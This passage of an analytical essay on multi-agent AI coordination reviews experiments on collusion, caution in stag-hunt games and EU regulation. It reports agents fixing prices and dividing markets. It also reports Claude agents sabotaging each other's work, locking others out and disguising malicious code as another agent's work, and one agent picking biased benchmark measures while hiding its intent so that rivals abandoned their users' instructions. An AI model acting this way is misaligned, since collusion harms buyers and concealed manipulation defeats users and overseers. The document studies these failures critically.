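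Liability would make an agent pay for losses that it passes on. If its neighbour were protected, an unprotected agent would then expect to pay 100 for its own losses and 200 for its neighbour's, so protection would be worthwhile at any cost below 300. But the injured party has to prove where the loss came from. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish that the bomb which destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London.

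Insurance could avoid the question of blame, but separate insurers would not solve the problem. If the neighbour was unprotected, an insurer covering only the first agent would cut that agent's premium by 80 for protecting itself, which is less than the 90 that protection costs. An insurer covering both agents could require both to protect themselves and cut each premium by 100. It would also have to check that they did, since people who expect compensation have less reason to be careful.

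### Agents that predict each other too well

Software agents can harm one another without hostile intent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test by the AI company in which agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. To get their jobs accepted, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each request took its sender almost no effort but used capacity that the others needed. A small charge or a limit on requests is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

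The harm can also fall on people outside the group. In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

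Predicting the other driver correctly prevents a jam in the overtaking game, but correct predictions can also let sellers keep overcharging their customers. Suppose four sellers buy at 10, sell at 14 and share 100 customers equally, so that each makes 100 a round. A seller who cuts its price to 13.99 gets every customer and makes 399 that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10, nobody makes anything from then on. A seller who foresees this does better to leave its price at 14, which earns it 1,000 over ten rounds instead of 399.

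The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices if competition drove prices down to cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far above 10 the prices settled or how many times it ran the experiment, so the results can't show how common such collusion is or how much it would cost buyers.

### A market with public penalties

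In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside authority can prevent this kind of coordination. They set up a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms run by language models made the same two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. Each product's price started at 100 and fell by 1 for every 2 units of it that the firms made in total.

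At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and both products sell for 63.33. The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes only its cheaper product and limits output to 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,800. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues had found that language models often divided such markets even when they couldn't talk to each other.

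The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. The third added a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the evidence needed to move it from one to another. One program checked the published quantities for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product, and a second applied the penalties. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and a suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds. Firms that stopped dividing the market could regain good standing.

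Such a penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each firm gains about 356 a round by dividing the market, so if the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 1,422. On a profit of 1,800, a fine of 75 percent is 1,350, which is slightly too little, while a fine of 100 percent is enough.

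The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each pair had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90. The researchers graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels at the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
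| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The governance graph lowered the average grade for all six pairs. The written ban had no consistent effect, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so using different suppliers gave no protection. But the penalties didn't immediately deter the firms. Over the 90 runs, the authority issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine runs had no action against a firm.

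These results are good evidence that enforced penalties can change behaviour when written instructions do not. They are much weaker evidence that customers would benefit, because the grades measure how the firms divided production, not what they charged. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the same demand, that gives a price of 57.50, which is below the Nash equilibrium price but would still count as severe collusion on the researchers' scale.

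The profits raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which is what they would earn in 27.6 rounds at the Nash equilibrium. Each agent could see up to 30 past rounds, so the runs probably lasted more than 30 rounds. If so, the firms that divided the market earned less per round than competing firms would, and some of what looks like collusion may have been poor play.

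Firms could also collude without affecting the grade. If each made 30 units of both products, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,500 a round. That is more than they would earn at the Nash equilibrium, but the run would get a grade of 0. The detector might catch this, because one of its signals is a long period of very similar quantities. The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested markets with more than two firms or with open communication.

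Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such systems in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They argue that because tests of single agents can't detect collusion, designers should also arrange the agents' surroundings so that following the rules is in each agent's interest.

### What European rules ask

The European Union has begun to address interactions between AI systems in its rules, though so far in general terms. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

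Companies that sign the code must look for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market. The chapter lists possible sources for them to consider, including a model's tendency to collude, conflict or fail to coordinate with other AI systems, and its access to and interactions with those systems. A company that identifies a systemic risk must analyse it and may proceed with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

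Every signatory must also assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list has no separate item for harm from interacting agents. Ordinary price-fixing might not count as a systemic risk, since the smaller, faster models in the Cournot experiment could already divide a market.

The code's chapter requires appropriate safety measures and gives techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, including ways to identify models and monitor incidents, only as examples. Nugteren overstates this duty in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* by writing that the code requires such techniques.

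The Act itself applies more widely. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, although agents are not a separate legal category. An agent that counts as a high-risk system will have to meet additional requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

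Nugteren points out that the Act already requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own part of an incident. The makers of advanced models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while the makers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so the full account may reach nobody. Many agents fall into neither group, and their providers have few duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also identifies transparency across chains of actions by several parties as a particular difficulty for companies trying to comply.

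### Whom to fine, and for what

Critics of shared rules can object that fines are useless if nobody knows whom to fine. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose, and that their operators can copy or repurpose them at will. In one of its experiments, agents with conflicting instructions disguised their malicious code as another agent's work.

Nugteren proposes giving agents identifiers that others can verify and keeping records of their interactions. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests learning from ships, which carry equipment that lets others track their position, speed and ownership. An agent is much easier to replace than a ship, so its identifier would be most useful if it led to a person or company accountable for the agent.

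Even when every agent is identified, it can be hard to tell which one caused the harm. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method picked out the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5 percent of the time, and the exact step 14.2 percent. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labelling the records and were still unsure about 15 to 30 percent of cases.

This is a serious problem for liability, but a fine for lacking protection does not depend on finding the cause of a loss. Before any bomb goes off, an inspector can check whether an airline screens its bags. In the Cournot experiment, the authority acted on published quantities and did not have to prove an agreement. This risks punishing innocent firms, since a firm with lower costs will naturally produce more. The researchers therefore set thresholds so that the authority would rarely accuse a firm that was competing,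 although it would miss some collusion.

The hardest agents to control are those whose operators are outside the authority's reach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published in 2026 by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes agents controlled by one organisation, agents controlled jointly by several, and agents in open environments. It warns that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach.

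One reply is that those who follow a rule can refuse to deal with those who don't. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require its members to screen their bags and to reject transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen. An online marketplace could likewise exclude agents without a verified owner, wherever they came from. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that agents do cooperate to protect themselves against shared risks, so such rules needn't wait for a government. But exclusion works only if outsiders need the members' business more than the members need theirs.

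Cooperation of this kind also raises the problem of collusion again. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common practices might prevent failures such as the flood of job requests. Yet its sellers used a private channel to fix prices almost as soon as they had one. A forum for safety rules would therefore need records that a competition authority could inspect, and penalties for discussing prices.

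## What caution costs in cooperation

A rule can forbid an agent to overtake, but it can't easily make an agent rely on a partner. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get a payoff of 4 only if both accept the risk of getting nothing. Agents designed to guard against one another may therefore miss these gains. Experiments have measured how much people lose in the same way.

### Groups that sink to the bottom

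*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test. In each round, every member of a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which later writers call an effort. Each member earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A member who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

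Any number is a Nash equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. The best equilibrium for everyone is 7, while 1 is the security strategy because it guarantees 70 cents. Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, and the experimenters announced only the lowest number after each round. In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7. By the tenth, 72 percent chose 1. The groups gave up almost half of what they could have earned, even though no student stood to gain from another's failure.

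Group size explains much of the fall, as it does in a stag hunt that needs many hunters. Suppose each of 15 other members will choose either 7 or 1. A member who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all 15 choose 7 and loses 60 cents otherwise. Choosing 7 therefore earns more on average only if each of the others is more than 95 percent likely to choose it, whereas in a pair 50 percent is enough. When Van Huyck and his colleagues had pairs play repeatedly with the same partner, most pairs reached 7.

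The cost of a failed attempt also affects how much effort people choose. When the experimenters dropped the charge of 10 cents per unit of effort, nearly everyone in the large groups chose 7. When they brought the charge back, the groups returned to the lowest numbers, although the members had just seen that high numbers were possible. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* (2005), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt varied the cost in a two-person version. Each unit of effort cost either a quarter or three quarters of what a matched unit earned. In both cases, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it, but efforts settled high when the cost was low and low when it was high.

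Other experimenters looked for ways to restore coordination. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber started with pairs and slowly added members who had seen the group's record. Some of these groups coordinated well with twelve members, while groups that began with twelve failed. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let coordination collapse in groups of four and then raised the bonus for a higher minimum, after which many groups recovered. Both methods need someone who controls the group's size or pay.

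### Hunters that turn to gathering

Slumbers and colleagues tested their risk-averse equilibrium (RAE) on a stag hunt played on a five-by-five grid. In RAE, agents penalise the variance that others cause. Two agents share the grid with a stag and two plants. If they move onto the stag together, each gets 5. An agent that meets the stag alone loses 2, and one that reaches a plant gets 2. The researchers trained agents by the same methods as in their driving experiment, then had agents trained by the same method play together.

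| Training method | Stags caught | Times gored | Plants gathered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAE | 0.48 | 5.65 | 19.87 |
| Nash | 28.11 | 4.42 | 1.09 |
| Self-play | 28.81 | 2.81 | 1.19 |
| Trembling-hand | 27.48 | 4.49 | 1.17 |
| Quantal response | 26.90 | 4.89 | 1.24 |
| Equal weight on all programs | 25.79 | 6.84 | 1.24 |

If these are counts for one agent, the Nash agents earned about 134 each and the RAE agents about 31. Slumbers and colleagues describe gathering as the safe solution, but the RAE agents were gored slightly more often than the Nash agents. That difference is small enough to have come from luck in training, but the table doesn't show that caution reduced injuries. The rules of the game may explain this. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, so an agent can't avoid it by declining to hunt, and two agents that stay together are rewarded when they meet it.

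The cautious agents were also more cautious than one would expect from their variance penalty γ. It was 0.15, below the 0.5 in the driving experiment, but the rewards here add up to much larger totals. Suppose a hunter earns 134 with another hunter and nothing with a gatherer, while a gatherer always earns 31. An agent that maximizes only its average reward should hunt unless its partner gathers more than 77 percent of the time. With γ at 0.15, always gathering scores better than always hunting once the partner gathers more than about 4 percent of the time.

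The researchers also put RAE agents and Nash agents on the same grid for 1,000 test episodes. The Nash agents kept hunting the stag and were caught by it many times, while the RAE agents kept gathering plants and stayed safe. Slumbers and colleagues take this as evidence for caution, which it is for the owner of the RAE agent. But the Nash agents were hurt because their partners would not join the hunt, so the RAE agents' caution contributed to that harm. The Nash agents' strategies were also fixed. If they had kept learning, they would probably have switched to gathering too, leaving both sides with the lower reward.

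### Steadier returns, but lower ones

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, varied the strength of caution within one method. Their agents learn the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), in which agents dislike the risk that others cause and choose imperfectly. The agents play a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, where each receives a reward of 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that agent receives 0 and the other receives 2. A parameter τ sets how cautious the agents are. In these experiments a lower τ means more caution, the reverse of its meaning in the entropic risk measure.

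With τ at 0.5 or higher, pairs learned to hunt stag, and their joint return approached 60. With τ at 0.05 or lower, they settled on hares and a return near 20. The researchers call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, but with these payoffs neither equilibrium is. A hunter loses 2 by being the only one to switch, whether the pair was hunting stag or hare, so the products of losses that Harsanyi and Selten compare are equal. An agent that cares only about its average return should hunt stag whenever its partner is more than 50 percent likely to join in. In this game, caution therefore breaks the tie in favour of the equilibrium with half the payoff.

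Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner erratic. At each step, with some probability, it took a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction, instead of following its training. The cautious agents kept most of their return at every level of disturbance, while the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply. However, these results are relative to each agent's own return with a normal partner. An agent that keeps all of 20 ends up with the same return as one that keeps a third of 60. The cautious agents were steadier in this test, but they are better off only if partners are erratic enough to reduce the stag hunters' total return by about two thirds.

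The same researchers found no such sacrifice in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In ordinary play, agents earned about the same return at every level of caution, and agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium earned less. The researchers think the Nash method switched between equilibria from one step to the next, which disrupted the division of labour, whereas the RQE method always computes a single equilibrium. When the partner behaved erratically 30 percent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while the Nash agents and the least cautious RQE agents kept less than 40 percent.

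One likely reason for the contrast is that the kitchen has no safe option to pursue alone. A cautious hunter can abandon its partner and still earn 2 each time by hunting hare, but a cook that abandons the soup earns little, so a cautious cook has to work around its partner's mistakes.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired cooks that had trained separately. The moderately cautious cooks earned two to three times as much as their Nash partners. Both cooks share the reward for a delivery, so the gap presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as loading the pot. It doesn't by itself show that these pairs delivered more soup.

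### Caution about payoffs and caution in learning

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that designers have applied caution in the wrong place. They study two agents that learn while playing the stag hunt repeatedly. When one agent experiments with hunting hares, the other sometimes gets a bad result from hunting stag. It can't tell whether its partner is experimenting or has changed strategy, so it may start to avoid the stag, which gives the first agent bad results when it hunts stag. In their main example, a joint stag hunt pays 5, hunting stag alone pays −5 and a hare pays 2, so hunting stag pays more on average only if the partner also hunts stag more than 70 percent of the time.

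A cautious agent needs its partner to be even more reliable before it will cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues score an uncertain payoff as its average minus β times its standard deviation, an approximation to a measure called entropic value-at-risk. The hare's payoff is always 2, so its score stays the same. The stag's payoff depends on the partner, so its score falls. The required reliability rises from 70 percent to 74 percent when β is 0.1, and to 94 percent when β is 1. (Their formula gives only 75 percent when β is 1, because it divides by the range of the payoffs one time too many.) They call the effect of caution a paradox, because a method meant to protect the agent from an unsteady partner makes cooperation more likely to collapse. Caution has this effect in any game where cooperating is the risky option and withdrawing is the certain one.

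They therefore leave the payoffs alone and change how strongly the agent reacts to them. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag. After each attempt at the stag, it multiplies the lesson it draws by a trust factor,

1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

The factor is smallest when the partner is hardest to predict. At p̂ = 0.7 and β = 1, the factor is 0.83, so the agent reacts about a sixth less strongly to both successes and failures. Its reaction to hares does not change.

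This can lower or raise the reliability the agent requires, depending on its baseline, the average of recent rewards against which it judges each new one. Ganguly and colleagues, however, say that it lowers the requirement in any symmetric coordination game. Suppose the baseline is 4 and the partner is 70 percent reliable. The stag and the hare are both worth 2 on average, so both fall short of the baseline by 2. The trust factor shrinks only the stag's shortfall, to 1.65, which makes the agent more willing to hunt the stag and lowers the required reliability to about 66 percent. If the baseline is 0, both options exceed it by 2, the factor shrinks only the stag's excess, and the required reliability rises to about 74 percent. If the baseline is exactly 2, the requirement doesn't change.

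The method may then help a successful pair stay together through a period of poor results, as the researchers intend, but it would hinder a pair that has been doing badly. The size of the predicted benefit is also uncertain. The researchers' formula lowers the requirement in the main example from 70 to 68 percent, but their table of predictions lists 58 percent.

The experiments don't settle the matter. In the main one, an agent trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random strategy at every step. The agent learned to hunt stag with β at 1 and hare with β at −1, while an ordinary learning program hunted stag about 63 percent of the time. But the opponent wasn't learning, and the method is meant to solve a problem that learning partners create. The random opponent also hunted stag only about half the time. Hunting stag yields 5 if the partner joins in and −5 if it doesn't,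 so it averages about 0 against this opponent. Hunting hare yields 2, so an agent that kept hunting stag would be making a mistake.

A further test compared values of β when 40 percent of the partner's behaviour was noise. Agents with β at 1 or 2 fell to about 50 percent cooperation, while those with β at 0 or −1 stayed above 90 percent. The same value of β thus did best in one test and badly in the other. The researchers also call β = 1 risk-seeking in the first test but risk-averse in the second. Agents with no adjustment kept cooperating in the second test, although the theory predicts that their cooperation would collapse. These problems do not affect the argument against cautious payoffs, which rests on arithmetic, but the proposed remedy still needs a convincing test.

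### The case for optimism

If caution raises the trust that cooperation requires, an agent with the opposite attitude should need less of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea by reversing the entropic risk measure. In place of the imagined adversary, an optimistic agent has an imagined friend, who changes its partner's probabilities for the better and incurs the same kind of penalty for large changes. Its value for an uncertain payoff X is

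(1/β) · ln E[e^(βX)]

where a larger β means more optimism. The table applies both versions to the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0.

| Attitude of the agent | Partner's reliability needed to hunt stag |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious, strength 1 | 88% |
| Cautious, strength 0.5 | 73% |
| Cares only about the average | 50% |
| Optimistic, strength 0.5 | 27% |
| Optimistic, strength 1 | 12% |

Two strongly optimistic agents will end up hunting the stag together even if both begin by acting almost at random. But a strongly optimistic agent will also keep hunting the stag when its partner joins in only 15 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.6, when it could get 2 by hunting the hare.

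Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The agents do best if both stand at position 2, but they lose 10 if one is there and the other is one step away. Standing together at position 4 is a worse equilibrium, but a partner's mistakes do less harm there. Agents that maximised their average reward mostly ended up at position 4, while optimistic agents mostly reached position 2. In a second task, two agents tilted a table to keep a ball at its centre. Averaged over ten training runs, the best optimistic version scored 169.2 and ordinary learning scored 167.1. That gap is small compared with the spread between runs, so the ring task provides better evidence for the method.

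These tests favour optimism partly because all the agents share one reward, so none of them can gain by exploiting a trusting partner. The optimism also disappears if the agents settle on fixed actions. Once nobody acts at random, the imagined friend has no probabilities left to change, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any such set of fixed actions is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Optimism therefore helps agents choose an equilibrium while they learn. During training in a simulator, a loss of 10 does no real harm. After training, real partners may keep making mistakes, and an optimistic agent will keep giving those mistakes too little weight.

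### Where caution raises payoffs

In the overtaking game, guarding against the other driver's worst plausible behaviour raised both drivers' average payoffs. Lanzetti and colleagues also report that this kind of caution raised payoffs in congestion games and in competition between firms.

In the ordinary stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, caution by contrast never improves the best available outcome and eventually makes it worse. A hunter who expects a perfectly reliable partner but guards against departures of up to ε prepares for one who turns up with probability 1 − ε. Hunting stag is then worth 4(1 − ε) in the worst case, which is at least 3 as long as ε is no more than 0.25. Up to that point, the hunters can still get 4 each, as they could without caution. Beyond it, only the hare equilibrium remains and each gets 3.

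The games differ in how a cautious agent's response affects the others. A cautious driver overtakes less, a cautious firm produces less, and a driver who fears congestion avoids the busy road. These responses leave more for the other agents. But when a cautious hunter abandons the hunt, its partner loses the stag. Caution can also lead an agent to contribute more to a joint task. When two agents push a quantity towards zero, each can make up for a weak push by the other, so an agent that fears a weak push pushes harder. In the minimum-effort game, nobody can make up for the weakest member, so fear of a low effort leads everyone to lower their own.

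Before choosing a level of caution, a designer can ask whether the other agents would be better or worse off if this one took its cautious option. The answer may differ between situations, even for the same agent. A delivery robot helps others by waiting for them at a crossing, but it does not help its partner by waiting to see whether the partner will lift the other end of a crate.

### When to risk a failed attempt

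In games like the stag hunt, the decision for an agent that cares about its average comes down to two amounts. If G is what successful cooperation adds to the safe payoff and C is what a failed attempt takes away from it, attempting to cooperate pays when the chance of success is above

C / (C + G)

In the ordinary stag hunt, G is 1 and C is 3, so hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner cooperates is above 75 percent. If a failed attempt injured the hunter and C were 1,000, the chance would have to be above 99.9 percent. Hardly any partner is that reliable, so a cautious agent would give up very little. If C were 0.1, the chance would need to be only about 9 percent, and a cautious agent would give up most of what it could gain.

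Repetition makes small losses from failed cooperation easier to accept. Suppose the partner either always hunts stag or never does, and one attempt reveals which. Over N rounds, the hunter risks losing C once and may gain G every round, so the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of a willing partner is above C/(C + NG). In the ordinary stag hunt, that threshold is 23 percent for ten rounds and 3 percent for a hundred. With C at 1,000, it is still 91 percent for a hundred rounds. An agent that will meet the same partner often should therefore be willing to test it, provided that the agent can survive the test. This also fits the success of Van Huyck's fixed pairs, whose members could risk choosing a high number early to see whether their partner followed.

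Communication can raise the chance that cooperation succeeds before anyone takes a risk. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and colleagues tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). In their game, a player earned 1,000 points if both took the risky choice, 0 for taking it alone and 800 for the safe choice, so the risk was worth taking only if the other player was more than 80 percent likely to take it too. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome. When one player could announce a non-binding choice in advance, about half of the pairs reached it in the later rounds. When both players could, about nine in ten did. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found in 2007 that such messages also greatly improved coordination in minimum-effort games with groups of nine.

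Non-binding messages are less useful when a player who intends to play safe gains from the other's trust. Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game in which the safe player earns 8 if the other takes the risk and 7 if not. Such a player will announce the risky choice whatever it means to do, so the announcement carries no information. In the ordinary stag hunt, a hunter who plans to take the hare gets 3 either way, so it has no reason to lie. The hunters in Slumbers and colleagues' study faced the same kind of choice but couldn't send messages. A single truthful signal from the gatherers could have spared the Nash agents many of their injuries, if they had been trained to respond to it.

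## Whether agents can judge what other agents will do

Every method of guarding against other agents, except a security strategy, needs a forecast of what they will do. A driver who maximises expected utility or penalises variance has to estimate p, the probability that the other driver pulls out. A driver who guards against a range of behaviour has to decide where to centre that range, and a car on a motorway relies on a figure for how hard the car ahead might brake. If agents make these forecasts badly, these methods work less well.

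Predicting what another agent will do takes several abilities. A driver has to notice the other car, infer where its driver wants to go, and foresee how that driver will react when someone pulls out. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack the rest. The robot that freezes in a crowd notices every pedestrian and may know where each is heading, but it doesn't foresee that they will make room for it.

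### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic ran an experiment that required all of these abilities. In each episode, three copies of one of its Claude models worked on separate virtual machines. Anthropic told each copy to translate the same Python server program into a different language. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

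All the models soon noticed that something was interfering with their work. They assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. At first, none of the agents was hostile, because each was only following its instructions. But they couldn't tell this from the overwritten work, since an agent with conflicting instructions and a hostile agent would both overwrite it. When they retaliated, the other agents responded with real sabotage, which made the mistaken belief look correct.

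Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

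The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended, which makes the models' behavior look better than it was. Mythos models often locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model consistently considers what other agents are thinking and foresees how they will react. It attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring inability to consider other agents' goals. It also notes a tension between developers' desire for agents that overcome obstacles without supervision and their desire for agents that stop and ask a person when a situation is ambiguous.

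The experiment can't separate these explanations. A model that stops to ask whenever something unexpected happens could reach a truce without foreseeing anything. A better test of foresight would be to ask each agent what the others were about to do, then compare its answer with what they did.

The best evidence of foresight comes from several Mythos 5 episodes in which the agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its written reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen choosing measures for that purpose. The other agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. Foreseeing the others' reactions helped end the conflict, but it also gave one agent an unfair advantage, and nobody asked the losing users whether they agreed.

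### Whom to believe

An agent often has to rely on what others tell it. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody had told it that a scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models' route choices fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

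In a test called a hidden profile, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which of two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members also knew facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. An agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Over 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority about 85 percent of the time in Mythos 5 groups but only 17 to 36 percent of the time in groups of the other models, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

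Making agents more distrustful would help with the liar but make the groups perform worse. Suppose three agents favour one option and a fourth disagrees. A listener should ignore the fourth agent if it is lying, but follow it if it holds the decisive fact. A listener that follows lone dissenters with probability t is right with probability 1 − t in the first case and t in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the listener is right half the time whatever t is, so no general level of trust solves the problem.

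The listener has to distinguish a liar from an agent that alone knows a fact. A liar's report may contradict what other agents saw, whereas a fact that only one agent knows need not contradict anyone. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that it made some such distinction, since being more or less trusting overall would have helped it on only one. But a careful liar could invent facts that nobody else can check. Anthropic notes that people deal with this through institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which penalize lying and can still protect a lone witness.

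Both tests leave out part of what a driver has to judge. The agents already knew the others were there, and the scripted scouts didn't react to the agent's choices. The lying test measures whether an agent can detect an unreliable source, which is a step towards inferring the source's goals. In the hidden-profile test, an agent must also realise that others lack a fact it knows, and persuade them of it.

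### Drivers that learned different rules

Agents can also fail when they share a goal and none of them lies. In the ambulance experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two cars on a two-lane road blocked an emergency vehicle approaching from behind because they had learned to give way on opposite sides. A copy of GPT-3.5 drove each car, one trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to the drivers in words, and each driver then chose a simple action, such as moving to the right lane.

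Copies without this training rarely blocked the road, so learning the local rules made the cars much worse at dealing with an unfamiliar car. The trained cars blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations, and would presumably have done so in all 40 if each had kept perfectly to its own rule. The researchers did not ask either car to predict the other, and neither car could tell the other which rule it followed. The experiment therefore tests whether the cars' learned behaviors are compatible, but provides little evidence about whether the cars could have worked out each other's behavior if given the chance.

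Hammond and colleagues explain why skill alone can't solve this problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can prepare without knowing its opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees it a minimum payoff against any opponent. But drivers who share a goal may have several equally good rules, and a driver who follows one perfectly can still block a driver who follows another. The researchers call their experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and continuous controls.

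Training agents separately doesn't always cause such failures. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested separately trained agents in simulated traffic, for example after moving them from Boston to Singapore. Five agents trained by the same method from different random starting points drove about as successfully with one another as with copies of themselves. These agents shared a training method and a city, whereas the two drivers in the ambulance experiment were given opposite rules. Cars from different manufacturers would probably differ more than these agents did, but less than those two drivers.

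### Predicting a copy of oneself

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, directly tested whether predicting one another helps agents. In their main task, two copies of a language model had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls, without communicating. For some targets, if both agents chose the same one, neither got it. To take the others, both agents had to choose the same one at the same time.

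Some agents reasoned about the scene without predicting what others would do. Others used theory of mind, the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs and aims to others. They predicted their partner's next choice, picked the best response and corrected their beliefs after each step. The researchers' method, theory of scene, makes no predictions. Each agent works out what the task requires, divides the work among the whole team, and takes the part that matches its label, "leader" or "follower".

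The researchers also used two existing tests, the cooking game Overcooked and GovSim. In GovSim, five agents harvest a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to twelve rounds.

| | No prediction | Theory of mind | Theory of scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success when dividing targets | 40.7% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| Success when sharing targets | 96.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Success with both kinds of target | 56.7% | 54.0% | 99.3% |
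| Average of the three | 64.7% | 71.1% | 99.6% |
| GovSim: share of rounds survived | 26.5% | 32.2% | 85.2% |
| GovSim: total harvest | 155 | 207 | 400 |
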